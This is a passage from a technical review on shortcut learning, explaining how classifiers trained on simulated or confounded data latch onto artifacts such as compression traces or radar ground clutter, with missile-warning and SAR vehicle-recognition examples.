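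The mechanism follows from cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let m be the margin, meaning the network's output multiplied by the correct label, so a large positive m is a confident correct answer. An example's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its influence on the next weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start of training, m is about zero and this factor is about 0.5. If the artifact alone raises m to 10, the factor falls to about 0.000045. The example then has about 11,000 times less influence on the weights, although it still contains a usable signature that the network has not learned.

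In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) prove that further strengthening the stronger of two linked features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features, and a very wide network that behaves almost as a linear function of its weights. A reduced response is milder than the complete neglect that Shah and colleagues observed. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It shows that syntactic features can hold back the learning of semantic ones if the loss is much more sensitive to the syntactic ones, and it reports measurements that support this assumption.

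Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every move right by following the arrows. The book still contains the information needed to learn chess, but training does not push the network to use it.

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, penalizes large outputs so that no single feature can make the network extremely confident. One test used handwritten digits whose color agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test. Spectral decoupling scored 68.4% on the test, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray images. The network had learned both shape and color, but shape now outweighed color.

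This result probably overstates what a missile warning developer could achieve. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the size of the penalty on the test condition, as they tuned every method they compared. To do the same, a missile warning developer would have to tune on real attacks. Their training data also contained many digits with the "wrong" color, while a training set with a pure label-source confound contains no missile that lacks the artifact.

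### Equal scores, different detectors

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can fail after deployment. In a structural failure, the best model for the training data must use the misleading feature, as in the worked example, and retraining produces the same defect. In an underspecified failure, the training procedure can return many models with nearly equal held-out scores, only some of which work in deployment.

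The worked example produces the second kind if the signature is as strong as the artifact, with means of +3 and −3 for both. Detector A uses only the signature, s, and detector B uses only the artifact, a. Each misclassifies 0.135% of the examples in the held-out test. On real missiles, where a is near −3, detector A detects 99.87% of them and detector B detects 0.13%.

D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in several fields. Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that rate, not β or D individually. Many pairs of values fit the data identically but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The simulated epidemic followed the model exactly, so the disagreement cannot be due to a faulty model.

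They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary test gave little indication of how accurate it would be on the pixelated images.

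The medical case is closer to a change of sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained 10 classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point, and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The classifiers' performance varied more on those images than on the standard test. Two classifiers had similar confidence patterns for all four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. This evidence is weaker than the pixelation result because the test had only 287 images from the new camera.

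In a genomics study, researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from different but closely related genetic markers. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants, and their ranking on that group correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on other participants.

These experiments show that models with equal scores can differ greatly, but most do not identify the feature responsible. D'Amour and colleagues did examine one shortcut in language models, and found that models trained identically except for the seed differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes linking gender and occupation. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulation to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model outperforms another.

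### Why more data from the same simulator cannot settle it

A larger held-out test cannot expose a shortcut. In the earlier example of the extra decimal place, detectors A and B disagree on about 2,700 of a million test examples, and each is right on about half of those.

Real missiles might give a value of *a* near +3, as the simulated ones do, or near −3. Detector B works in the first case and fails in the second. The simulator and the real background are the same in both cases, so the training and test data are also the same. No analysis of those data alone can show which case is true, regardless of the method or the amount of data.

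Held-out scores can also favor a detector that does worse on real missiles. Detector C, which uses s + a, is the best possible rule for this training distribution. It makes about 11 errors per million held-out examples, so a developer would choose it over A. But its mean score on real missiles is 3 − 3 = 0, so it misses half of them.

Data in which the two features disagree would settle the choice quickly. A single real missile would nearly decide between A and B, because A is about 740 times more likely to report it. Deciding between A and C would take more missiles, and 10 reports in a row would favor A by about 1,000 to 1. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that can separate two such candidates. Here that test would be an example with a missile's signature and the background's value of a.

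More simulated data can change which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is imperfect. A simple rule gives the shortest total when there are few examples, because L matters most, but with many examples D matters most, so an accurate rule gives the shortest total even if it is complex.

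Suppose the signature rule takes 5,000 bits more to describe than the artifact rule but saves 0.05 bits per example. It gives the shorter total description after 5,000/0.05 = 100,000 examples, so a developer with fewer examples would benefit from simulating more. If the artifact rule is both simpler and more accurate, as in the first worked example, the signature rule gives a longer total description however many examples are added.

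More training data does harm when the artifact is complex and predicts the label very accurately. Marty and colleagues tested this with digit images that carried small watermarks from a bank of random patterns. Networks learned the digits first, but with more data they also learned the watermarks and came to rely on them instead. Across the setups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues note that their theory covers rules that use separate features, while real networks shift gradually between features. Even so, the result means that generating more attacks with the same simulator could make a good detector worse, by giving the network enough examples to learn the simulator's subtler regularities.

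### When a strong signature or varied artifacts help

An artifact does little harm if the missile's real signature is much clearer than the artifact. Suppose the signature's means in the worked example are +m and −m, while the artifact's remain +3 and −3. The best score is then ms + 3a, and a real missile's mean score is m² − 9, so the detector reports more than half of real missiles only if m is above 3. It reports 92% at m = 4 and more than 99.99% at m = 6. A developer might argue that a burning rocket is clear enough for the detector to rely on its signature. That argument is weakest for dim or unfamiliar missiles, which are also the ones a developer most needs to simulate.

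Training can favor the artifact even when the signature identifies every missile without error and the artifact adds no information. When a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent with cross-entropy loss moves toward the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Without random variation, the simulated missiles in the worked example lie at s = 1, a = 3 and the background lies at s = −1, a = −3. The largest-margin score is again s + 3a. A real missile at s = 1, a = −3 scores −8, so the detector misses it every time.

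Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that some counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each had one feature that always predicted the label, a shortcut that was numerically 10 times as large but predicted it only 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% when they reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the noise in the exceptions. They prove that this happens when the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs.

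Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push every example toward the same margin. In their linear setting, with more examples than input dimensions, a classifier with equal margins depends only on the perfect feature. This guarantee holds only if some examples contradict the shortcut. If a matches the sign of y in every training example and its size never varies, a rule that uses only a also gives equal margins.

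*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a simple boundary is enough. Even then, a classifier can rely on a spurious feature for two reasons. The first is geometric, because the few examples that break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label are easier to fit individually than the many that follow it. The second is statistical, because the imbalance between these two groups distorts gradient descent. If neither problem is present, the classifier ignores the spurious feature. The most direct way to remove both is to make the artifact equally common with and without a missile.

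Varying an artifact stops a classifier from using it only if the variation breaks the artifact's link with the label. In the first worked example, suppose the developer randomizes a enough to raise its standard deviation in training from 1 to 3, but leaves the means at +3 and −3. The best weight on a falls from 3 to 1/3, and detection of real missiles rises from 0.6% to only 50%. With a standard deviation of 10, detection reaches 82%. If a has the same distribution in both groups, its best weight is zero and detection reaches the full 84%.

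If an artifact still partly predicts the label, a large share of training examples may have to contradict it before a classifier stops favoring it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a linear model with a core feature of strength β_c and a spurious feature of strength β_s that agrees with the label in a share α of examples. The model favors the spurious feature when β_s(2α − 1) is greater than β_c. If the artifact is three times as strong as the missile signature, the model favors it whenever α is above two thirds, so at least a third of the training examples would have to contradict the artifact to prevent this.

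LaBonte and Muthukumar are more optimistic about long training. In their simulations, the network eventually learned the real signal when examples that contradicted the shortcut were common enough, although it kept the shortcut in a separate group of units. In a simplified calculation for one unit, the signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that contradict the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 when λ is 1 in 10 and 0.014 when λ is 1 in 1,000, which is nearly 30 times slower.

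Varying several artifacts in the training data can help a model handle artifacts the developer has not identified. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), training two vision-language models on more kinds of misleading cues improved their accuracy on kinds they had not seen. It also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who tested only on those would miss the improvement.

Another approach is invariant risk minimization, which looks for a rule that works equally well across several training sets. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested it on text with a cue linked to actors. Ordinary training scored 87.0% when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label, while the invariant method scored 72.6% and 67.1%. The method can detect an unreliable cue only if the cue's relation to the label differs between the training sets. Two simulators with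 different noise models could provide that difference. But if every missile in both sets is simulated and all the background is real, any trace the two simulators share would still predict the label perfectly.

The developer must also choose among these methods and their settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, most of them designed for unfamiliar kinds of data, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best. It argues that any such method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. A developer who has only simulated missiles to select on would rank models by the same held-out score that favored detector C.

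## Controlled experiments with planted and accidental image artifacts

Researchers have tested these predictions mostly on ordinary photographs, because real examples of every class are plentiful. They can plant an artifact in the training images, train a network, then remove the artifact and measure how far accuracy falls, a measurement nobody can make with real missile attacks.

### Changing the fine detail of images

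In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked whether image networks depend on fine statistical patterns that people ignore. They used two standard datasets of 32-by-32-pixel color images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers).

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form the fine detail. Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of each collection. One lacked the high frequencies. The other lacked about a tenth of all frequencies, which they picked at random once and removed from every image. People could still recognize the objects. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them, with these error rates for CIFAR-10:

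| Training images | Error on unaltered images | Error without high frequencies | Error without a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without high frequencies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without a random tenth | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on the images without high frequencies had an error rate of only 7.1%, so those images still held enough information to classify them. The other networks failed on them because they depended on the missing detail. A 92-layer network had almost the same gaps, so extra depth did not help. The largest gap was about 8 percentage points on the house numbers, compared with 28 on CIFAR-10.

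This failure differs from a label-source confound because Jo and Bengio altered all ten classes in the same way, so the alteration gave no clue to the label. As with idealized noise, a missile detector could fail like this even if its simulator rendered attack scenes and quiet scenes in the same way.

Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that the network had learned anything deeper than tolerance of those particular alterations. Their experiment did not test it on a fourth version.

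*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) later linked frequencies to labels, using artificial datasets in which one class had extra energy in a distinctive frequency band. Several network designs recognized that class best, whether the band was low or high. The planted pattern was therefore easy to learn, but the paper does not settle which frequency patterns become shortcuts.

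### Adding camera defects to synthetic images

Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, studied the estimation of disparity and optical flow, two tasks for which real training data are scarce. Disparity is how far each point shifts between the two views of a stereo camera, which gives its distance. Optical flow is how far each point moves between two video frames.

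For the stereo task, Mayer and colleagues added a particular camera's blur, which was worst toward the edges, and its oversaturated colors to clean computer-generated scenes. They judged by eye that a network trained on the degraded scenes produced much finer detail on that camera's real images than one trained on the clean scenes. They also imitated the color fringes that arise because each pixel of a typical camera measures only one color. Adding the fringes improved the score on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, by 5%. The true gain may be larger, since the two networks differed mostly at the outlines of objects, where KITTI has few measured distances.

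Realism in the scene itself mattered much less. For the motion task, a network trained on pictures of chairs pasted onto photographs had an average error of 5.73 pixels on an animated film, while one trained on a more realistic three-dimensional dataset had an error of 6.64. Changing the lighting model moved the error only between 4.16 and 4.41 pixels, but tripling the size of the movements in the training data raised it from 4.60 to 5.75. By analogy, a developer might gain more from getting the range of missile speeds and brightnesses right than from rendering realistic clouds.

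These results are encouraging for simulation, but the tasks gave the models little opportunity to learn a shortcut. The models had to estimate distance or movement at each pixel, which neither blur nor color fringes reveal. Mayer and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for object recognition.

Artifacts harm recognition more when the classes differ only in fine details. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) added an image generator's artifacts to real training photographs at increasing strengths. Any amount reduced accuracy at telling aircraft models apart, but accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, did not fall much until the artifacts were fairly strong. Telling one missile type from another is probably closer to the aircraft task.

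### Recognizing where an image came from

A network can use a simulator artifact only if it can detect one, and classifiers can often detect which dataset an image came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 collections a photograph belonged to. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Part of the reason was subject matter, since some collections had more cities and others more countryside. But when they cropped images from five collections to show only cars, a classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection tended to have side views, and another had many racing cars. These patterns resemble a simulator's scenario conventions, but they come from the choices of photographers and curators.

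Models transferred badly between the collections. They scored an average of 53.4% at finding images that contain a car when training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The non-car images contributed to this drop. Torralba and Efros tested car detectors against non-cars pooled from six collections, and for three of the collections performance fell by about 20% because the detectors confused some of the unfamiliar objects with cars.

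Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and three very large, varied image collections from the internet. After training on a million images from each collection, a network correctly identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 adjustable weights reached 72.4%.

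Compression or color rounding could have revealed which collection an image came from, so Liu and He trained and tested new networks on images that they had blurred, covered with noise or shrunk. Accuracy stayed at 75% or more with noise and 78% or more with blur, which suggests that the networks also used larger patterns. As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into three parts. Networks could memorize which part each training image belonged to, but they did no better than chance on new images. The high scores therefore came from real differences between the collections.

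Liu and He could not identify most of those differences. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) set out to do so. Researchers have applied the same test to driving scenes, license plates and brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

Image generators leave traces in the images they produce, and different generators can share these traces. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on real photographs and images from a single generator, ProGAN. They tested it on 11 generators using average precision, a score on which guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Without extra processing of the training images, the detector scored 100% on ProGAN and 96.3% on a closely related generator, but only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN. When they randomly blurred or compressed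 many of the training images, the BigGAN and GauGAN scores rose to 88.2% and 98.1%.

For a program that sharpens low-resolution images, though, the same processing lowered the score from 93.6% to 63.9%, presumably because blur and compression hid the program's faint traces. Still, the shared traces suggest that using two missile simulators may not be enough to break a shortcut.

### When a network uses the source

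A network trained for another purpose will not necessarily rely on the source, because the source may not predict the label. Consider a network that can recognize simulated data perfectly and a training set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 quiet scenes. If 900 of the attacks and 100 of the quiet scenes are simulated, the rule "simulated means attack" is right 90% of the time. If 500 of each are simulated, the rule is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

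The balance must also hold within each kind of scene. Suppose half of each class is simulated, but at night all the launches are simulated and all the quiet scenes are real, while by day all the launches are real and all the quiet scenes are simulated. Source and time of day together then determine the label.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) show that recognizing a trace of how an image was taken or processed is different from being misled by it. They examined 47 widely used networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers alone, a simple classifier could often tell how strongly an image had been compressed. For several networks trained on captioned photographs, it picked the correct one of six compression levels more than 80% of the time. It could also identify the camera's manufacturer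 well above chance with 95% of the picture covered.

Ramos and colleagues then classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. Assigning compression levels to the training images at random usually lowered accuracy only slightly, compared with giving every image the same level. Accuracy changed much more when they tied compression to the label. It rose when training images of the correct class had the same compression level as the test image, and fell when those of the wrong classes did.

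They found a similar effect with cameras, using 730 pairs of photographs of the same object or scene, one from a smartphone and one from an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the networks had to find its partner. Some networks that did this almost perfectly fell below 85% when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the starting photograph.

The most direct experiment plants the confound during training. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 22 settings of JPEG, which saves space by discarding detail. All the settings were fairly high quality, so the differences were hard to see. They assigned one setting to each class and varied the share of images that received their class's setting. The rest received a random one.

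When the setting had no link with the class, the trained network's output predicted the setting barely better than chance. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same planted link and fell on the original test images. A developer who tested only on images with the planted link would have concluded that the network was improving.

Stojnić and colleagues also looked inside the networks, which process an image in five successive blocks. Information about compression was easy to recover after two blocks in every network they examined. It then faded in a network trained on the original images, but kept getting clearer in one trained with a strong planted link between compression and the image labels, which made the information useful for classification.

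Networks trained with the planted link also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although neither was linked to the classes. They appear to have learned to detect faint traces in general, which matters for simulators with many artifacts. Some corrections also generalized. One that Stojnić and colleagues trained only on compression reduced sensitivity to other traces as well.

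*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a similar design, adding noise or a small square to skin photographs and chest X-rays. The artifact is associated with one diagnosis in the training images but appears equally often with both diagnoses in the test images, so a network that relies on it cannot score well.

A missile warning developer has fewer ways to break the link between data source and label. If every attack is simulated, the source is independent of the label only if every scene without an attack is simulated too. The model is then trained on no real sensor data, and the failure that Jo and Bengio measured becomes the main worry. Injecting simulated missiles into real recordings avoids this problem only if the developer processes the recordings without missiles in exactly the same way as the ones with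 them.

### Detectors that learned compression and size

The clearest accidental case comes from datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images, where developers unintentionally let file properties differ between real and generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined one large dataset, GenImage. Its real photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEG files, most of them saved at quality 96 out of 100. Its generated images come from eight generators and are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. The real photographs also vary in size, while each generator produces images of one fixed size. Grommelt and colleagues found the same compression mismatch in five other datasets.

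Detectors trained on one generator were almost perfect on new images from that generator and much worse on images from most of the others. To test whether compression contributed, Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95, average accuracy across the generators was only 53.9%, because the detectors classified most of the generated images as real. They still classified real photographs correctly.

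Compression might have caused that result simply by erasing the generators' own traces. They therefore ran a second test on real photographs of faces that had never been compressed and contained no such traces. A detector trained on images from the Midjourney generator correctly classified 80.45% of these photographs as real. Its accuracy rose to 94.84% when they compressed the photographs at quality 95, to 98.93% at quality 90 and to 100% at quality 60. The detector was therefore using compression as a cue that a photograph was real, but this cannot have been its only cue, because it classified most of the uncompressed photographs correctly.

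Image size had a subtler effect. The detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so large photographs undergo more resampling than small ones. Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors on equally compressed images, because differences in compression would have hidden any other effect, and then tested them on real photographs of many sizes. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-by-128-pixel images did well except on very small photographs. One trained on Midjourney's 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images did worse on large photographs. In both cases, the errors were concentrated among photographs close in size to the generator's images.

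Removing the confounds from the training data improved accuracy. When Grommelt and colleagues retrained with equal compression in both classes, average accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. They then also matched the image sizes and used equal numbers of real and generated images of each subject, which left about 75,000 of the 320,000 training images. Average accuracy across all the generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, and a second type of network improved by a similar amount.

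Two details complicate that last comparison. The new detectors were tested with the uncompressed images converted to quality 96, to match their training, and matching the images' subjects as well as their sizes may have helped. The direction of the result is still hard to explain unless the original detectors had relied partly on the wrong cues. Accuracy also fell in the one case where the size cue had been useful. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which generates images of the same size.

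Grommelt and colleagues explain why randomly compressing some training images, as Wang and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. The real photographs were already compressed once, so compressing them again leaves traces that the generated images, compressed only once, don't have. Grommelt and colleagues list Wang and colleagues' dataset among those with mismatched compression, so the detector trained on it may also have partly learned to recognize compression. A developer who adds artificial noise to both simulated and real infrared scenes would have the same problem, because the real scenes would then contain two kinds of noise.

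Other researchers accepted the finding and changed their tests. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on real and generated images with matching compression, and on generated images that show the same content as real ones.

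### Training on generated images

The previous cases concern detectors built to tell real images from generated ones. Other researchers train ordinary classifiers on generated images and test them on photographs, which is closer to training a missile detector on simulated scenes. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) summarizes the current view that generated images often contain artifacts and differ from real data, which can hurt performance if developers use them indiscriminately.

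Some of the difference between generated and real images is in their content. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from their names. A classifier trained on real photographs recognized 68.5% of the images, and 72.2% after the researchers rewrote 105 ambiguous names. Some of the original images had shown the wrong object, and adjusting noise or texture would not have corrected that.

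Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. They expected these images to be free of camera and compression traces, since no camera had taken them, but the network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The generator probably reproduced traces from the real photographs it had learned from. If so, a developer who replaces a physics-based simulator with a generator trained on real infrared recordings could inherit the confounds in those recordings.

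Mixing generated and real images can create a confound. Generated images are often used to fill in combinations that a real dataset lacks. *From Fake to Real* (2023) finds that adding them directly makes a model sensitive to the differences between real and generated images. It proposes training first on a balanced set of generated images and then only on real ones, so that all the images within each stage come from the same kind of source. This is hard to apply to missile attacks because the second stage needs real examples.

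*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes to test whether classifiers rely on the background. Classifiers trained on generated images did about as well as a strong classifier trained on real photographs, and all were robust to the background change.

*Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) reports an advantage of synthetic training data. It compared a traffic-sign classifier trained only on synthetic images with one trained on real photographs that was 98% accurate. In maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, those pixels were concentrated on the sign for the synthetic-trained classifier and scattered across the image for the other. Such maps are weaker evidence than an accuracy test, but the result has a plausible explanation. Someone who generates the images can put any sign in front of any background, whereas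 real signs tend to stand in typical places. Users of a missile simulator can do the same by varying launch sites, weather and timing independently of the label.

### From photographs to a few pixels

These experiments used pictures in which the object fills much of the frame, whereas a distant missile may fill only a few pixels. Compression artifacts matter less for a warning satellite that sends raw sensor readings to the ground. However, small images still carry traces of their source. Liu and He's networks correctly identified which collection an image came from 68.4% of the time when the images were 32 by 32 pixels.

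A small target has a weaker signature, but an artifact that covers the whole frame is less affected by the target's size. Suppose simulated noise is 1% stronger than real noise and independent from pixel to pixel. A classifier that only measures the noise in a 256-by-256-pixel frame would tell simulated frames from real ones about 96% of the time. In a 32-by-32-pixel patch, it would be right only about 59% of the time. Cropping tightly around a possible target therefore removes much of the cue. But if the classifier receives 20 successive patches, as it might while a missile's engine burns, it would be right about 84% of the time.

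Some remedies that work on photographs would also have drawbacks for missile detection. Stojnić and colleagues reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing by training on blurred, recolored and gray copies of the images, but ordinary accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point. Recoloring would be of little use for a sensor with one infrared band. Blurring by 1.5 pixels would reduce the peak of a one-pixel target from 10 times the noise to less than 4 times.

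## Radar and infrared models trained on synthetic data and tested on measured data

Researchers outside government cannot test a missile classifier on a real attack, but they can train a vehicle classifier entirely on simulated radar images and measure how well it recognizes real ones. The United States has released thousands of real radar images of tanks, trucks and other vehicles, and researchers have simulated the same types of vehicle.

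Most of this work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. "Synthetic" in the name refers to the way the radar imitates a very long antenna, so a SAR image can be either measured or simulated.

### How radar makes an image of a vehicle

The antenna transmits hundreds or thousands of pulses as it moves past the scene. Each pulse sweeps through a range of frequencies, and a filter matched to that sweep converts the delay of each echo into a distance. The antenna's motion lets a computer work out where along the flight path each echo came from, because the Doppler effect gives echoes from objects ahead of the antenna a slightly higher frequency than echoes from objects behind it. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* and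 note that metal structures dominate the image.

A SAR image of a vehicle has three regions. The target is the vehicle, which appears as a cluster of bright points. The shadow is the dark area behind it, where the vehicle blocks the beam. The rest is clutter, the echo from the surrounding ground.

### The MSTAR shortcut

The standard public dataset is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which Sandia National Laboratory collected in the 1990s for the US military. The usual test covers ten vehicles, including tanks, armored personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train a network on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

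Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that MSTAR's training and test images show exactly the same vehicles in the same positions. The ground around each vehicle is therefore the same in both sets. All of it is flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, explain that the height, density and water content of the vegetation change its radar echo. A network can use those differences to identify the vehicle. This regularity comes from measured data, but it affects a classifier in the same way as a simulator artifact.

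In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored highly by using the shared clutter. They warned against assuming that MSTAR scores would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached more than 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

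Shaya repeated the test with a modern network. The images were 128 pixels square, and Shaya set the central 96-by-96-pixel square to zero in both training and test images, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, and 74.9% of the time when the zeroed square was 64 by 64 pixels.

Traces of the vehicle in the frame probably don't explain most of the result, because accuracy would then have fallen more between the two square sizes. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch still scored 39.9% when only an 8-pixel frame remained. The frame could still contain some traces. A vehicle 2.5 meters high casts a radar shadow about 9 meters long at 15 degrees, so the tips of some shadows may have reached past the blanked square. Radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can also leave echoes outside the vehicle's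 outline.

These tests show that the clutter identifies the vehicle, but a network trained on whole images might still ignore it. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, tested this by training a network on complete MSTAR images and then blacking out regions of the test images:

| Regions left visible | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|
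| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle did. The network correctly identified the BTR70, an armored personnel carrier, 70% of the time from the clutter alone but only 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. For the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, it was correct 4% of the time from the clutter alone and 99% of the time from the vehicle alone.

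The black patches probably caused some of the errors, because the training images had none. Blacking out the shadow reduced accuracy by 33 percentage points, even though the shadow was already dark. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to the ZIL truck when its prediction is uncertain, which could explain why it classified 97% of those trucks correctly from clutter alone.

Shaya's network scored 98.5% when it was both trained and tested on images that were black outside a 64-by-64-pixel square around the vehicle. The vehicle and its immediate surroundings therefore contain nearly all the information a classifier needs. Belloni and colleagues' network had the same information but did not learn to rely on it alone.

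### Measuring the share of each region

Li and colleagues measured how much the target, shadow and clutter regions of an image each contributed to a network's decisions. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts with noise in place of all three regions, then restores them one at a time and measures how much each raises the network's score for the correct vehicle. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution over the six possible orders.

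Applying this formula to Belloni and colleagues' percentages gives a rough check. If the network would be right 10% of the time with nothing visible, clutter contributes (23 − 10)/3 + (65 − 34)/6 + (27 − 16)/6 + (98 − 33)/3 = 33 percentage points, the target 41.5 and the shadow 13.5. The shares are then 47% for the target, 38% for clutter and 15% for the shadow. Li and colleagues found similar shares of 45%, 36% and 20% for A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images.

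Across the eight networks examined, the share of ground clutter ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it exceeded the share of the target. Test accuracy did not reveal this reliance on clutter. The network with the largest clutter share had the highest accuracy, 98.2%, while the one with the smallest share had 97.2%.

Li and colleagues then obtained stronger evidence than the clutter share alone by changing a suspected cue, the signal-to-clutter ratio. This ratio compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground, and it differed between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images. The team rescaled the clutter to give every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, which removed the link with vehicle type. The clutter share fell, so the networks had been using the ratio. Networks with many weights still relied heavily on clutter, apparently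 through its texture, which rescaling does not change.

In A-ConvNet, the clutter share also rose early in training and then declined. This fits the theory that networks learn simple features first, although one network's training curve is weak evidence.

### The story of the tanks and the weather

Books and lectures on machine learning often illustrate this kind of failure with a different story. The US Army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it did very well until someone tried it on new pictures. In the story, all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

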